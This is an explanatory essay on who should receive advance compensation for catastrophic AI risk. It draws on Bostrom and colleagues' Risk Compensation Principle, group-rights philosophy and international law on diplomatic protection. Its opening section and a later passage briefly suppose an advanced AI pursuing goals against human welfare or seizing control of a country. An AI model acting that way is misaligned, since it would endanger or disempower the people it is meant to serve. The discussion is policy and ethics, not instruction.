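# Who should receive compensation for AI risk: persons, states or communities

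## What compensation for AI risk is, and the four roles in a claim

Compensation for AI risk is money that the people who build advanced AI, or profit from it, would pay to the people it endangers. They would owe it for the danger itself, so it would be due even if nothing ever went wrong. It is so far only a proposal, and it raises the practical question of whose account the money would go into.

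The danger is a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity, or all of it. People might use a very capable AI system to cause one, for instance by having it design a virus deadlier than smallpox, or the system might cause one itself. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) argues that a machine can in principle far exceed humans at whatever matters for gaining power. He thinks such a machine may arrive fairly soon, though he grants that the timing is more open to debate than the possibility. Unless its developers manage to give it goals that fit human welfare, it may pursue other goals at humanity's expense. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the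 wording of the question.

### The Risk Compensation Principle

Economists call a harm an externality when it falls on outsiders and the people behind the activity do not pay for it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists catastrophic risk among the possible externalities of AI, alongside more familiar ones such as emissions and leaked personal data. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) base an argument about fairness on this risk externality. They imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If somebody builds a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability across the board, she shares the risk with everyone else, though nobody asked her. They argue that fairness therefore requires that she also get a commensurate share of the benefits if things turn out well.

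Bostrom and colleagues generalise from her case to the Risk Compensation Principle. Under this principle, policymakers who aim at the public good should consider arranging compensation for people whom someone else's activity exposes to risk, and the compensation should reflect the probable harm. The reason to do so is especially strong where full compensation after the event is impossible or unlikely. Policymakers are only expected to consider compensation, and Bostrom and colleagues address the principle to anyone who already gives fairness some weight, without trying to prove that everybody should. The principle also leaves open how the girl would get her share. Her family might receive cash, her government might receive revenue, or her village might receive something to share.

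Bostrom and colleagues warn in a footnote against discouraging useful risk-taking. Suppose an experiment earns its sponsor $1 million, benefits outsiders by $10 million and puts $2 million of expected harm on others. If the sponsor doesn't have to pay for the harm, it runs the experiment, and the world is $9 million better off in expectation. If it must pay for the harm but gets no credit for the benefits, it would lose $1 million, so it cancels the experiment. Charging for harmful externalities while ignoring beneficial ones can therefore be worse than ignoring both. This mostly bears on how much developers should pay, but it also gives some reason to fund compensation from an AI windfall, the very large profits that advanced AI may bring, because a developer would pay a levy on those profits only after succeeding.

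### Why payment would have to come before the harm

Normally, an injured person proves the injury in court and then collects compensation from whoever caused it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this can fail because the victim may be dead, or because the party at fault may lack the money or insurance to pay. An AI catastrophe could easily involve both problems. Commercial insurance cannot solve this, because literally existential risks are commercially uninsurable, a point that *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats as obvious. The remaining option is advance compensation, a payment for exposure to a risk, made whether or not the harm happens.

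*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, by the philosopher Richard Endörfer (2025), describes a case that helps to show what is odd about paying people for a risk in advance. Ten million people live under flight paths and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million chance, over a lifetime, of serious injury from falling aircraft parts, so about ten of them will be injured. One of them is Jeb, an Amish farmer, who loses an arm. If the harm is valued at $1 million per victim (an invented figure, for easy arithmetic), the airlines could pay ten victims $1 million each after the accidents, or pay all ten million residents $1 each beforehand. Both options total $10 million, but if the airlines pay in advance, Jeb gets only $1 for the loss of his arm. Endörfer finds this callous, and argues that people in Jeb's position have a claim to compensation for the harm they actually suffer,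 with no discount for how unlikely it was.

That seems right for aeroplanes. Extinction is different because it would injure everybody or nobody, rather than ten people in ten million, and if it happened no one would be left to pay or collect compensation. Endörfer's argument still applies to a catastrophe that leaves survivors. A sensible scheme would not treat the girl's advance payment as settling any later claim for an actual injury.

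In *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk*, Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2023), argues from free-market premises that AI companies should pay people in advance for endangering them. He starts with a factory owner who fills the neighbours' air with lead dust and should pay for the damage. If the possible damage exceeds what the owner could ever pay, the owner should carry liability insurance. Otherwise the owner keeps the winnings from a gamble and leaves the losses to other people, which Soares regards as a form of theft. But an insurer could sell an AI company a cheap policy against the end of the world, knowing that it would never have to pay out. Soares therefore proposes that the company immediately pay each person it endangers for the risk to that person's life, and stop if it cannot afford to. Strictly speaking, this payment is a price, not insurance.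 Soares does not expect anyone to adopt the scheme, doubts that it is logistically feasible, and in practice favours a state-enforced shutdown of AI development.

The most obvious problem is that pricing a risk requires a probability, and there is no agreed one for AI because there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. Häggström holds that no reliable estimates exist for the release of a new AI model, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* describes the probability and the expected harm as inherently speculative. It is also unclear what the probability should apply to. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's view that a 2% chance of extinction would not be reason enough to halt AI development, and cautions against applying such a figure to each new model separately. At 2% per release, humanity's chance of survival drops below one half after 35 releases.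 Soares suggests that large prediction markets could supply the number, though nobody who bets on extinction can collect. Still, doubt about the amount is a poor argument for paying nothing, since courts routinely put rough figures on uncertain losses.

A deeper objection is that some people would accept no price. A person might take a one-in-a-million risk of death for a few dollars but refuse a one-in-six risk for any sum, especially if they are rich and more money means little to them. If the payment is meant to buy agreement, a single refusal blocks the whole project. Häggström makes a parallel point about informed consent, arguing that giving each person a veto would amount to banning any project that affects many people, while anything less leaves some people with a risk they never agreed to. Häggström concludes that AI companies need democratically legitimate collective consent instead.

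I think the objection defeats the picture of a sale.

Compensation for AI risk resembles the money a government pays a landowner when it takes a field for a railway. The owner has a claim to the money because the government did not wait for consent. Paying it does not show that the taking was justified. Similarly, the girl could have a claim to compensation and also a complaint that the developers should never have run the risk.

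Soares allows that a company might pay partly in a share of the value its technology later creates, and the share that Bostrom and colleagues have in mind for the girl would also arrive if things turn out well. Such a share is still advance compensation, because it does not depend on any harm. But a developer could promise humanity nine tenths of an enormous hypothetical fortune without changing what it does. Such a promise is worth something to a village in Azerbaijan only if someone can enforce it years later, which the girl cannot do alone.

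### The size of the bill

US government agencies that write safety rules value an average American life at around $10 million. Jones multiplies this by a 1% risk of death and gets $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per person (about $85,000). Jones asks how much to spend on making AI safer, so the figure measures what people would pay to avoid the risk. They could well demand more to accept it.

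The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects a world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026. At $100,000 each, the bill for a 1% risk would be $820 trillion. World output for 2026 should be about $128 trillion, according to the International Monetary Fund forecasts in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), so the bill equals about 6.4 years of output.

The American value is only illustrative, because what people can pay for safety depends on what they earn, and most people earn far less than Americans do. One crude correction is to scale the value of a life in proportion to output per head, which reduces the bill to about 118% of one year's world output, or $151 trillion. But this also values the girl's life well below a Californian's, which fits poorly with an argument that began from fairness to her. Assuming a smaller risk lowers the bill more than this correction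 does. At one chance in ten thousand, the American value gives $1,000 per person and $8.2 trillion in all, still over 6% of a year's world output.

So any real fund would pay a small fraction of the calculated sum. A $1 trillion fund, shared equally, would come to about $122 per person, roughly an eighth of one percent of Jones's figure. At that level, the choice of recipient starts to matter because of the cost of delivering the money. If it costs $20 to find the girl, check who she is and get the money to her, delivery takes about a sixth of her share, even without theft.

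### How the claim differs from earlier ones

Governments have often compensated large numbers of people, for example after wars and seizures of property. Those schemes generally start from an identifiable loss, such as the loss of a house, a job or a relative. With AI risk, the harm has not happened and may never happen. Nobody can list the victims, and everyone alive is a claimant, including the staff and shareholders of the AI companies.

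The girl therefore does not have to prove a loss or show which company caused it. She only has to show that she exists and that nobody has already paid her. But that is hard to show for everyone in the world, when even the number of claimants is uncertain. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives the United Nations projection for July 2026 as 8.3 billion, around 100 million more people than the Census Bureau's figure for the same month. Babies also join the class every day. Soares asks whether people not yet born should count as well, but leaves the question open.

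Earlier schemes can therefore provide good evidence about how compensation money is distributed and where it gets lost, but weaker evidence about entitlement, because they rarely had to decide what a person may claim for a danger that passed without causing harm.

### Four roles in one claim

"Who should receive the compensation?" runs several questions together. The *claim-holder* is the party to whom the developers owe compensation, and whom they wrong if they do not pay. The *representative* is the party with the right to assert the claim, negotiate over it or settle it for the claim-holder. The *payee* is the party into whose account the money goes, and the *spending authority* decides what to use it for. In a private debt one person often fills all four roles. For the girl, a different party could fill each of them:

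| Role | A person | The state | A community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim-holder | The girl, whose life is at risk | Azerbaijan, whose population is at risk | Her village, whose shared life is at risk |
| Representative | A parent, or a lawyer the family chooses | The foreign ministry | A village council |
| Payee | The girl, through an account in her name | The national treasury | A village trust |
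| Spending authority | Her parents, until she grows up | Parliament and the ministries, through the budget | A meeting of the villagers |

The same candidate doesn't have to fill all four roles. The foreign ministry could negotiate for every Azerbaijani while the money goes directly to families. The treasury could receive the money under a duty to pass it on, which would make it the payee and leave the spending decisions to the girl's parents. Or she could hold the claim as an individual while a village trust receives the payment and the villagers vote to spend it on a clinic. Four roles with three candidates each allow 81 combinations. Many make little sense, but more than three are worth considering.

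An argument about who fills one role does not settle who fills another. Even if the girl holds the claim, she should not necessarily get cash, because a clinic might do her more good than $122. A state may be the only party able to bargain with a foreign AI company, but that does not mean its treasury should keep the proceeds. The roles also need separate arguments because philosophers dispute whether persons, groups or states hold the right in the first place, and current plans for sharing AI wealth differ over who would get the money.

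*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a structured survey of 272 experts, who placed the main responsibility for dealing with most AI risks on developers and on governments, regulators and standards bodies, but judged other groups most vulnerable. A government that promotes its own AI industry could thus end up bargaining for its citizens, as their representative, over a risk it helped to create. That is a bigger worry for an American or Chinese citizen than for the girl, whose government may have little leverage.

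### Four tests for a recipient

*Leakage* is the share of the money that somebody steals or diverts before it reaches the people it is meant for. If a tenth of the girl's $122 disappears in a ministry and a tenth of the remainder in a district office, about $99 arrives. Less money tends to leak when fewer people handle it, but even a relative can empty a child's account. In a village trust, the risk is often elite capture, where the more powerful members control the group's money for their own benefit.

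*Legitimacy* is the right to fill a role. A party has it when the people affected have good reason to accept that it may take the money or sign away the claim. If a company picked a friendly charity to receive the girl's share, the charity would lack legitimacy, however honestly it spent the money. A national government usually has a stronger case, since other states already recognise its authority to deal for the country. Its own people may not accept that authority, though, while a village council may be accepted by its residents but not recognised abroad.

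*Administrative feasibility* is whether anyone can carry out the plan with tolerable expense and error. Paying treasuries takes some two hundred transfers, while paying persons takes 8.2 billion, along with a way to tell people apart and stop them from collecting twice. Strict checks add expense and also produce exclusion errors, which are failures to pay someone who has a right to payment. They could easily miss a girl without a birth certificate or a phone, for example. Paying a treasury avoids such errors at first, but it may only postpone the problem until the ministry decides which villages get anything.

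*Representation* is the relationship between the girl and whoever speaks or decides for her. It works well when her family can find out what the representative agreed to, object without danger, and replace the representative if they are unhappy. A body can have a valid legal title to act for her and still represent her badly. An unaccountable government, one whose people cannot find out how it spends money, object safely or remove it, fails as a representative even if its officials take none of the money for themselves.

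## Whether the right belongs to persons, groups or states

Representatives, payees and spending authorities all act for somebody, so an account of who should be paid has to begin with who holds the claim. Bostrom and colleagues want everybody whom AI development exposes to risk to be compensated, including at least all humans alive when the dangerous transition occurs. This wording suggests that the claim belongs to persons, but it would also fit a scheme in which the share of the girl in Azerbaijan belonged to her people or her state. They do not discuss the difference, which philosophers have debated in other settings, mostly in work on group rights.

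*Group Rights*, Peter Jones's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from two rival theories of what it is to hold a right. On the choice theory, the holder is whoever controls the other party's duty, and so can insist on it or waive it. On the interest theory, the holder is whoever has the interest that the duty protects. For AI risk, the choice theory raises the question of who may waive the claim, and the interest theory raises the question of who is worse off for being exposed.

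The two theories lead to the same answer for most adults but to different answers for the girl. A small child can't competently waive anything, so a strict choice theorist has trouble giving her rights at all. An interest theorist can say that the claim is hers and that her parents exercise it until she grows up. The interest theory is the better account here because AI endangers her whether or not she is old enough to bargain about it.

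### The person whose life is at risk

Suppose the girl can expect to live another seventy years, and AI adds a 1% chance that she dies very soon. In expectation, she has lost about eight months of life. If the catastrophe never comes, she lives the full seventy years, and it is hard to identify anything she has lost. Philosophers disagree about whether exposure to a risk is itself a harm. Defenders of advance compensation must hold at least that a person can be owed something for it. On any view, though, the expected loss of life is hers, not her village's or her government's.

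Safety from AI is a public good in the economists' sense, because nobody can be excluded from it and one person's having it leaves no less for others. It does not follow that the right to it belongs to the public as a group. The legal philosopher Denise Réaume shows this with clean air, which is also a public good. Each resident of a town breathes separately, and the air is good for one resident whether or not it is good for the next. A factory owner who fouls it can therefore violate each resident's right even if the town has no further right of its own. A catastrophe that killed everyone in a single event would likewise wrong each person.

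The argument from waiver supports the same conclusion. Brophy (2006), in *Reconsidering Reparations*, quotes a lecture on euthanasia in which the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that decisions mainly affecting one person's life, and meant to make that life go better, belong to that person. If the person can't decide, others should follow the standards that he or she chose. This principle fits a decision to give up a claim for danger to one's own life, but it fits the decision to build a superintelligence much less well, because that decision affects everyone's life rather than mainly one person's. So the girl's authority over her claim doesn't give her a veto over the technology.

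Giving up the money is also different from accepting the danger. Her father can refuse his $122 without changing anyone else's position. But if he agrees to run the risk, the developer cannot endanger him alone, and it still has no permission to endanger his daughter.

A government can have the authority to accept a risk for its citizens without owning the compensation for it. Governments license nuclear power stations, set speed limits and conscript soldiers without getting a waiver from each person affected. But a landowner who loses a field to a railway still has a claim to the money. The authority also stops at the border. A regulator in California can decide for Californians but has no standing to decide for people elsewhere.

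### What a group can lose

Suppose that the girl's village has its own language, as the mountain village of Khinalug in northern Azerbaijan does. An engineered virus kills most of the speakers, and she grows up in an orphanage in Baku where nobody understands her. She has lost her parents and neighbours, and also the life they shared in their language, which she could have only together with them.

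Réaume calls a language a participatory good, meaning that each person's enjoyment of it depends on others enjoying it too. She argues that if anyone has a right to such a good, it must be a group. James Morauta objects that it is logically possible for a single person to have a right that others speak the language with him. The arrangement would merely be strange, because he would have a say over his neighbours' lives that they themselves lacked. Peter Jones concludes that Réaume's argument relies on a moral assumption about people's equal standing as well as on the nature of the good. That correction seems fair, and most people would accept the assumption.

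Self-government is a similar case. If an AI system took control of a country without killing anyone, the citizens would together lose a power that none of them had held alone, and a theory that counted only deaths would leave out this loss.

The philosopher Joseph Raz worked out when individuals hold a right like this together. He set three conditions for a collective right:

1. Some interest of human beings justifies placing a duty on someone.
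2. The interest is one that individuals have, as members of a group, in a public good, and they have a right to the good because it serves them as members.
3. No single member's interest in the good would be enough to justify the duty.

Peter Jones gives the example of a city with dangerous traffic. One pedestrian's interest in walking safely can't oblige the city to build a network of walkways, but the interests of all the pedestrians together might. He adds that the pedestrians can hold a right to the walkways as a group even if they share only the interest that grounds it.

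Some of the demands people might make of an AI developer meet Raz's third condition, and others don't. A regulator, a testing programme or a halt to development costs roughly the same whether it protects one person or eight billion. The girl's interest alone may be too small to require any of them, but everybody's interests together are easily large enough. A right to safety measures could therefore be collective, with all of humanity as the group. Compensation is different because its cost depends on how many people are paid. Paying the girl $122 costs $122 plus delivery, and her own interest is enough to justify a duty of that size. Her claim to compensation for the danger to her life therefore fails the third condition, which makes it an individual claim. A claim to keep the village language alive could meet the condition, because one speaker's interest hardly justifies a school and a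 radio station, but the interests of a few thousand speakers might.

Raz's approach gives no special place to states or traditional communities. *Group rights and shared interests* points out that the approach treats stamp collectors, nations and the populations of states alike, as collections of individuals who share an interest. A government that wanted to own its citizens' claims to compensation would need a different argument.

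### Their right or its right

Such an argument would probably rely on a different idea of a group. Peter Jones distinguishes collective rights, which the members of a group hold jointly, from corporate rights, which the group holds as a separate body. A corporate right requires the group to have moral standing of its own, whereas the members' moral standing is enough to support a collective right.

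The easiest example of a corporate interest is a football club's interest in dropping a player who is off form. As a loyal member, the player shares that interest even though he would much rather play. The club also remains the same club as players come and go, whereas the set of people who jointly hold a right changes slightly with every birth and death. Jones thinks these changes matter little in practice, provided the members' interests stay much the same.

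Defenders of corporate rights disagree about which groups qualify. Christian List and Philip Pettit require agency, meaning that a group must form beliefs and aims, act on them with some consistency, and take on obligations. States, churches and companies can do this, but a linguistic community with no council or other way of making decisions would struggle to. Dwight Newman instead asks whether a group has interests of its own, so he includes cultural groups and even hockey teams. Among the critics, Jan Narveson holds that only individuals can literally reason or have values. Michael Hartney holds that only individual human lives have ultimate value, which in his view rules out moral rights for groups.

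Most of this scepticism doesn't apply to joint rights, because believing in them doesn't require believing in a group over and above its members. In *Individual and Collective Rights*, the philosopher Michel Seymour (2025) objects that individualism works like a religious principle in the arguments of Raz and Peter Jones, and he prefers a corporate view of peoples. His objection is reasonable against anyone who treats individualism as beyond question, but it doesn't show that a people has interests that would remain unmet even if all its members' interests were satisfied.

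If humanity goes extinct, no speaker remains to miss the village language. On the joint view, the loss then consists of what each speaker loses. Miodrag Jovanović believes that a collective can have value independent of its contribution to its members' well-being, and on that view the end of the language would be a further loss. Someone could therefore argue for an extra payment now to the language community, but it is hard to see how the speakers could use the money to make up for the loss of the language itself and not just their own losses. Group claims are stronger where some members would survive and have to live without what they had shared.

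Waiver is more worrying on the corporate view. Peter Jones notes that when standing belongs to the group, its members' separate wills don't count at all, so the group doesn't have to override them. A village council could then settle the claim about the language against the girl's wishes. Perhaps it should have that power, since somebody has to decide about a school, but that doesn't give it the power to settle the claim about her life.

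### Rawls's peoples and their critics

John Rawls's *The Law of Peoples*, an essay he later expanded into a book, contains the best-known case for treating whole societies as the parties to justice. It sets out a conception of right and justice for international law and practice. Rawls used a thought experiment from his earlier work on justice within one country, in which negotiators in an "original position" choose principles without knowing the particulars of those they represent. Each negotiator represents a person when the principles are for a single country, and a people when they are for relations between countries.

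The philosopher Thomas Pogge notes in *The Incoherence between Rawls's Theories of Justice* that Rawls's international negotiators care only about keeping their people equal, independent and well ordered, and give no weight to how poor any individual ends up. Rawls accepted this and described the arrangement as "fair to peoples and not to individual persons".

Rawls had a reason for focusing on peoples rather than individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Justice* explains that he replaced the usual liberal concern for impartiality with a concern for reciprocity and toleration. He wanted liberal societies to deal as equals with societies that are decent but not liberal. This view can support a respectable argument for paying AI compensation to countries. If an American company pays each Azerbaijani separately, on terms that Americans chose, it bypasses however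 Azerbaijanis make collective decisions. Paying the country would respect them as a people.

Pogge has a good answer to the general point. Rawls says that both liberal and decent societies care about their members' well-being, so their negotiators could give it some weight without imposing a foreign value on anyone. Pogge also asks which groups count as peoples. The Kurds and the Sámi live across several state borders, and Rawls doesn't say whether passport, culture, descent or choice decides membership, or whether a person can belong to more than one people. In a compensation scheme, these gaps would let some people collect twice and leave others with nothing. In *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, Buchanan (2000) takes Rawls's peoples to be societies organised in their own states. He objects that Rawls's rules suit a world that no longer exists and neglect conflicts between groups inside a state.

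Rawls also allows only peoples he considers well ordered to take part in the negotiation. If Azerbaijan did not qualify, no one would negotiate for the girl, although AI endangers her as much as it endangers a Norwegian. The restriction may make sense for rules about which governments deserve respect as equals, but it would be indefensible as a rule about who can have a claim for being put at risk.

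Charles Beitz's theory of international justice starts from individuals, and he treats Rawls as a serious opponent. In *Rawls's Law of peoples*, Beitz (2000) finds the main contrast in Rawls's tendency to see domestic societies as moral agents, with their own interests and a corporate capacity for responsibility over time. In Peter Jones's terms, a claim belonging to such a society would be "its" claim.

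One way to test that idea is to divide the money. If states were equal claim-holders, each of some 200 states might expect $5 billion from a $1 trillion fund. Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, would get $500,000 per person, and India a little over $3. Rawls isn't committed to this division, since peoples can be equal in standing without being owed equal sums. Still, almost anyone would want to adjust it for population. The natural reason is that more people are at risk in India, and someone who gives that reason is already counting persons.

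### National responsibility

The political philosopher David Miller gives a different argument for focusing on nations. In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), he argues that nations can have both outcome responsibility, which concerns who should bear the gains and losses from an action, and remedial responsibility, which concerns who should put a bad situation right. He compares nations to a firm that its employees control. If the majority votes for a cheap process that pollutes a river, the outvoted minority should still help pay for the clean-up, because they had a fair say in the decision and share in the firm's benefits. Miller accepts that national responsibility is harder to assign where rulers decide without their people.

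Miller's account is more useful for deciding whether Americans or Chinese should help to pay as nations than for deciding who holds the claim of the people they endanger. If a nation can owe things as a body, it seems natural that others can owe things to it as a body. But Miller's nations become responsible through what they do, and the girl's nation has done nothing to bring about AI risk and is merely exposed to it.

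Whether the right belongs to persons or states affects what happens after compensation is paid. If Azerbaijan receives its people's compensation and loses it in bad investments, does a girl who lives there have any further claim? Rawls thought that a society should bear the costs of its own earlier decisions, and that shifting them to other societies seems unacceptable. Pogge replies that some of those who bear the costs had no part in the decision, such as later generations and people whom a hierarchical society excludes from politics. Luck also affects how a decision turns out.

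Pogge adds that the harm from a national mistake depends on international rules. Lending rules don't allow a government to offer its country's children as collateral, so a country can't lose them through a reckless loan. In the same way, the rules of a compensation fund could prevent a government from borrowing against the girl's share or signing it away. Such rules wouldn't require denying that nations are responsible for their choices.

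### Owner or trustee

A state that receives money for its people's exposure to AI risk may be either the owner of that money or a trustee. If it is the owner, the claim to compensation belongs to the state, which can press it, settle it for less than it is worth in return for a trade agreement, or spend the proceeds on fighter aircraft. A citizen may think that is bad policy, but her complaint is the same kind she might have about any budget. If the state is a trustee, it legally controls the money but must manage it for its people. It has to keep track of the money, explain how it was used, and use it for their benefit. If it buys the aircraft merely because the generals want them, it has misused money that belongs partly to her.

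International law has traditionally tended to treat the state as the claim's owner, since a state that takes up its national's claim asserts it as its own. The trustee model is much easier to defend morally, and it doesn't require denying that groups exist or act. List and Pettit think that states can be persons of a kind, but that such persons should have only those rights that benefit individuals. Newman, who thinks groups have interests of their own, requires that a group's demands on its members serve the members' interests. The philosopher Leif Wenar similarly holds that a country's natural resources belong to its people and not to its rulers.

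A state can also own property outright, such as bridges, ports and archives. A catastrophe might destroy these, and a developer who puts them at risk could owe the state compensation. That claim is fairly small compared with claims for the lives at risk. Most people would say that even the bridges are there for residents to use.

The trustee model has its own weakness, because any government can call itself a trustee. A private trustee who steals can be taken to court. But if no court will hear the girl and no election can change anything, calling her government a trustee doesn't give her a way to make it act as a trustee should.

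### Who pays and who receives

Reparations for past injustice raise the same choice between persons and groups, for both payers and recipients. The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule analysed this choice in a 2003 article. *Getting Reparations for Slavery Right*, a hostile reply by Brooks (2004), gives their definition of reparations as payments to a large group of claimants for wrongs that were mostly lawful at the time and for which the law now bars a compulsory remedy. The payments must also be justified by the past wrong rather than by a future benefit. Brooks objects that this definition leaves out apology and reconciliation. It also leaves out advance compensation for AI risk, because the harm has not happened, but Posner and Vermeule's analysis of payers and recipients still applies.

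Posner and Vermeule call the strictest position ethical individualism. On this view, a person has to pay only if he committed a wrongful act, benefited from it or could have benefited from it, and groups as such have neither rights nor duties. A "soft" version lets an organised body such as a company or a government carry the obligation, so shareholders or taxpayers pay for decisions they didn't make. Ethical collectivism goes further and covers looser groups, such as races, whose members pay or receive because they belong to the group. In another version, based on moral taint, people pay to clear themselves of a blameless association with a wrong.

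Applied to AI, each pairing of payer and recipient leaves its defender with something to justify:

| Payer | Recipient | What a defender must justify |
|---|---|---|
| The executives who took the risk | Each person at risk | Linking particular executives to the danger, and expecting them to have enough money |
| An AI company | Each person at risk | Charging shareholders who made no decision |
| An AI company | A village or people | Charging those shareholders, and giving a group what its members are owed |
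| A country's taxpayers | Each person at risk | Charging citizens who may have opposed the technology and are at risk themselves |
| A country's taxpayers | Another state | Charging those citizens, and trusting the other state to act for its people |

The United States has compensated both individuals and groups. Posner and Vermeule's list of programmes, which Brophy reproduces, includes $20,000 for each Japanese American internee and payments to tribes for seized Indian land. Posner and Vermeule found it puzzling that some advocates insist on paying only the actual victims, yet are content to take the money from taxpayers who did nothing wrong. Brophy doesn't think this is incoherent, because legislatures constantly spend public money to repair harm that taxpayers didn't cause, and a scheme that required every payer to be a wrongdoer would just be a lawsuit. He recommends linking recipients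 closely to the injured, and payers only loosely to the wrongdoers.

Slavery and AI risk differ most in how the recipients are connected with the wrong. The people who were enslaved are dead, so their descendants must be connected with it through inheritance, continuing harm or membership of a group. Davis, an economist, considers the current individualist arguments for American reparations unpersuasive, partly because they depend on Locke's theory of natural rights. Whether or not Davis is right about slavery, the people whom AI endangers are alive now, so a scheme can connect each of them with the danger directly, without relying on a group.

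### Paying a group and its members

If both the girl and her village have claims, a developer may worry about paying twice. Suppose the village has 500 people, whose shares of a $1 trillion fund are $122 each, or $61,000 in total. If the developer pays the villagers that sum and then pays the village trust another $61,000 for the danger to the same 500 lives, it has paid for the same risk twice. This is clear on the joint view, because the people who hold rights together are the same people who hold them separately. A corporate theorist can say that the trust is a different claimant, but would have to identify a different loss to justify the second payment.

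Gray (2010), in *A No-Excuse Approach to Transitional Justice*, notes that Germany compensated Israel as well as individual Holocaust victims. Israel based its claim on the cost of resettling refugees, which was separate from what the survivors themselves had suffered. The same test for the village is whether anything would still be owed if every villager had been fully compensated for the risk to their own life. At least in some cases, a trust that claims for the language would still have a claim.

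But the case for a group payment depends on the catastrophe. The usual figures for the value of a life reflect what people would give up to reduce their own chance of dying. People who die lose family, friends and the chance to speak the village language, all of which presumably affects how much they would give up. A further payment for the loss of shared life in an extinction would therefore count much of the same loss twice. The survivor in the Baku orphanage is alive, so no payment for the risk of her death covers what she has lost. A group payment on top of the individual ones is thus easiest to justify for the risk of disasters that people survive, including a loss of self-government in which nobody dies.

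Compensation is harder to calculate when groups overlap. The girl belongs to a village, a linguistic community, a nation and perhaps a religion, and each could present a claim that includes her. A fund would have to ask each group to identify the particular shared good at risk. Otherwise it would pay the most for people who belong to the most groups.

### From the claim-holder to the payee

So the main claim, for danger to life, belongs to each person. Groups can have additional claims for goods that their members could only have together, and a state holds its claim mostly on behalf of its people. This does not settle whose account the money should go into.

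A claim can belong to a person and still be hard to satisfy in cash. Villagers who would all prefer a clinic could agree to pool their money in a village trust, which would receive the payments while the villagers still held the claims. Conversely, a linguistic community might have a valid group claim but no council that anyone trusts, and a fund might do better to pay for lessons that each family chooses. A child's money has to go through an adult or an institution.

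Cost may also excuse paying someone other than the claim-holder. *Reparations as Rough Justice* (Vermeule, 2012) defends compensation schemes that no ideal principle would support, on the ground that doing nothing is also a scheme, one that pays nothing. If a fund can't find the girl for less than $122, paying somebody who will spend the money on her behalf is better than leaving her out.

Who holds the claim still limits what a payee may do. A trust or treasury that receives the girl's share needs a reason that concerns her, for example that it can reach her more cheaply or buy her something worth more than cash. Bostrom and colleagues give a reason for leaving some of the spending to people themselves. They expect most people to prefer guaranteed power over their own life to a 10% chance of power over ten lives.

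A developer that pays a treasury, knowing that the money will go no further, still morally owes the girl her share. It is much like someone who owes money to a neighbour and gives it to a cousin who is known to keep it. Whether the girl could do anything about the debt depends on whether her government had the power to settle the claim for her.

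## When governments settle their citizens' claims

When a foreign state wrongs a citizen, international law has traditionally allowed the citizen's own government to take up the claim, settle it on whatever terms it finds acceptable and tell the citizen afterwards. Lawyers call this *diplomatic protection*, or espousal. Governments have sometimes settled claims against private companies in much the same way, which is closer to what a government would do with an AI developer.

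### How a state takes up a claim

Suppose the father of the girl in Azerbaijan runs a repair shop in a neighbouring country, and the police there seize it without paying him. He normally has to try the local courts first. If they don't help, he can go to the Azerbaijani foreign ministry, which checks that he was a citizen when he lost the shop and that he still is. The ministry then decides whether to act. It may protest, negotiate or, if both states have accepted an international court's jurisdiction, bring a case there. Once the ministry takes up the claim, the dispute is between the two states, and the father is not a party to it.

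If many citizens have lost property in the same way, the governments often agree on a lump-sum settlement, a single payment that closes all the claims. The money goes to the Azerbaijani treasury. Some countries pass a law to divide such payments among the claimants, and others have added them to the budget. The state therefore represents the claimants, receives the money and often decides how to spend it.

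### Why the state could keep the money

The classic statement of the rule comes from a case about Mavrommatis, a Greek businessman who had contracts with the Ottoman authorities for public works in Palestine. Greece complained that Britain, which governed Palestine after the First World War, would not fully recognise the contracts. In 1924 it took the case to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. The Court held that by taking up a national's case "a State is in reality asserting its own right", namely the right to have other states treat its nationals as international law requires.

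If the claim belongs to the state, the state can do what it likes with it. *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Protection with commentaries* (2006), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, describes how far courts have taken this principle. In the Barcelona Traction case of 1970, the International Court of Justice called the state the sole judge of whether, how far and for how long to protect a national. A dissatisfied national has no remedy in international law and can only turn to the courts at home. Edwin Parker, who decided claims between the United States and Germany after the First World War, wrote in 1924 that a government has complete control over the money it receives and may even give it back.

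The Commission calls the underlying idea a fiction and an exaggeration. The rules require Mavrommatis to have stayed Greek until Greece presented the claim, which shouldn't matter if the injury were really to Greece. States also calculate damages from what the person lost. The fiction had a decent purpose, since private persons then had no rights of their own in international law, and nobody could complain about an injury to one of them unless it was treated as an injury to a state. Individuals now have many such rights, but still few ways to enforce them.

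Parker softened that remark in the same decision. He said that when a government demands money for a named person and gets it, that person is the real owner, and he doubted that any government had ever refused to hand over such an award, except in cases of fraud or mistake. He treated lump sums differently because nobody has decided how much of the money belongs to each claimant. A claimant therefore has no specific amount to sue the treasury for.

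### Article 19 and the Diallo judgment

In Article 19 of its draft, the Commission recommends that states consider taking up serious cases, take account of what the injured people want where feasible, and pass on any compensation after reasonable deductions, such as for costs. The Commission admits that handing over the money is probably not settled practice and that states don't feel obliged to do it, but it thinks fairness and human rights support the recommendation.

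The International Court of Justice moved in the same direction in *Ahmadou Sadio Diallo (Republic of Guinea v. Democratic Republic of the Congo)* (2012). Diallo, a Guinean, had lived in the Congo for 32 years and was trying to collect debts owed to his companies when its government detained him for 72 days and expelled him. Guinea asked for more than $10 million for his lost earnings and the lost value of his companies, and got nothing for either. The Court awarded $85,000 for his suffering and damaged reputation and $10,000 for his belongings. It awarded the money to Guinea and said the sum was intended to repair Diallo's injury, but it did not order Guinea to give it to him. In a separate opinion, Judge Cançado Trindade (2012) argued that the right to reparation belonged to Diallo himself.

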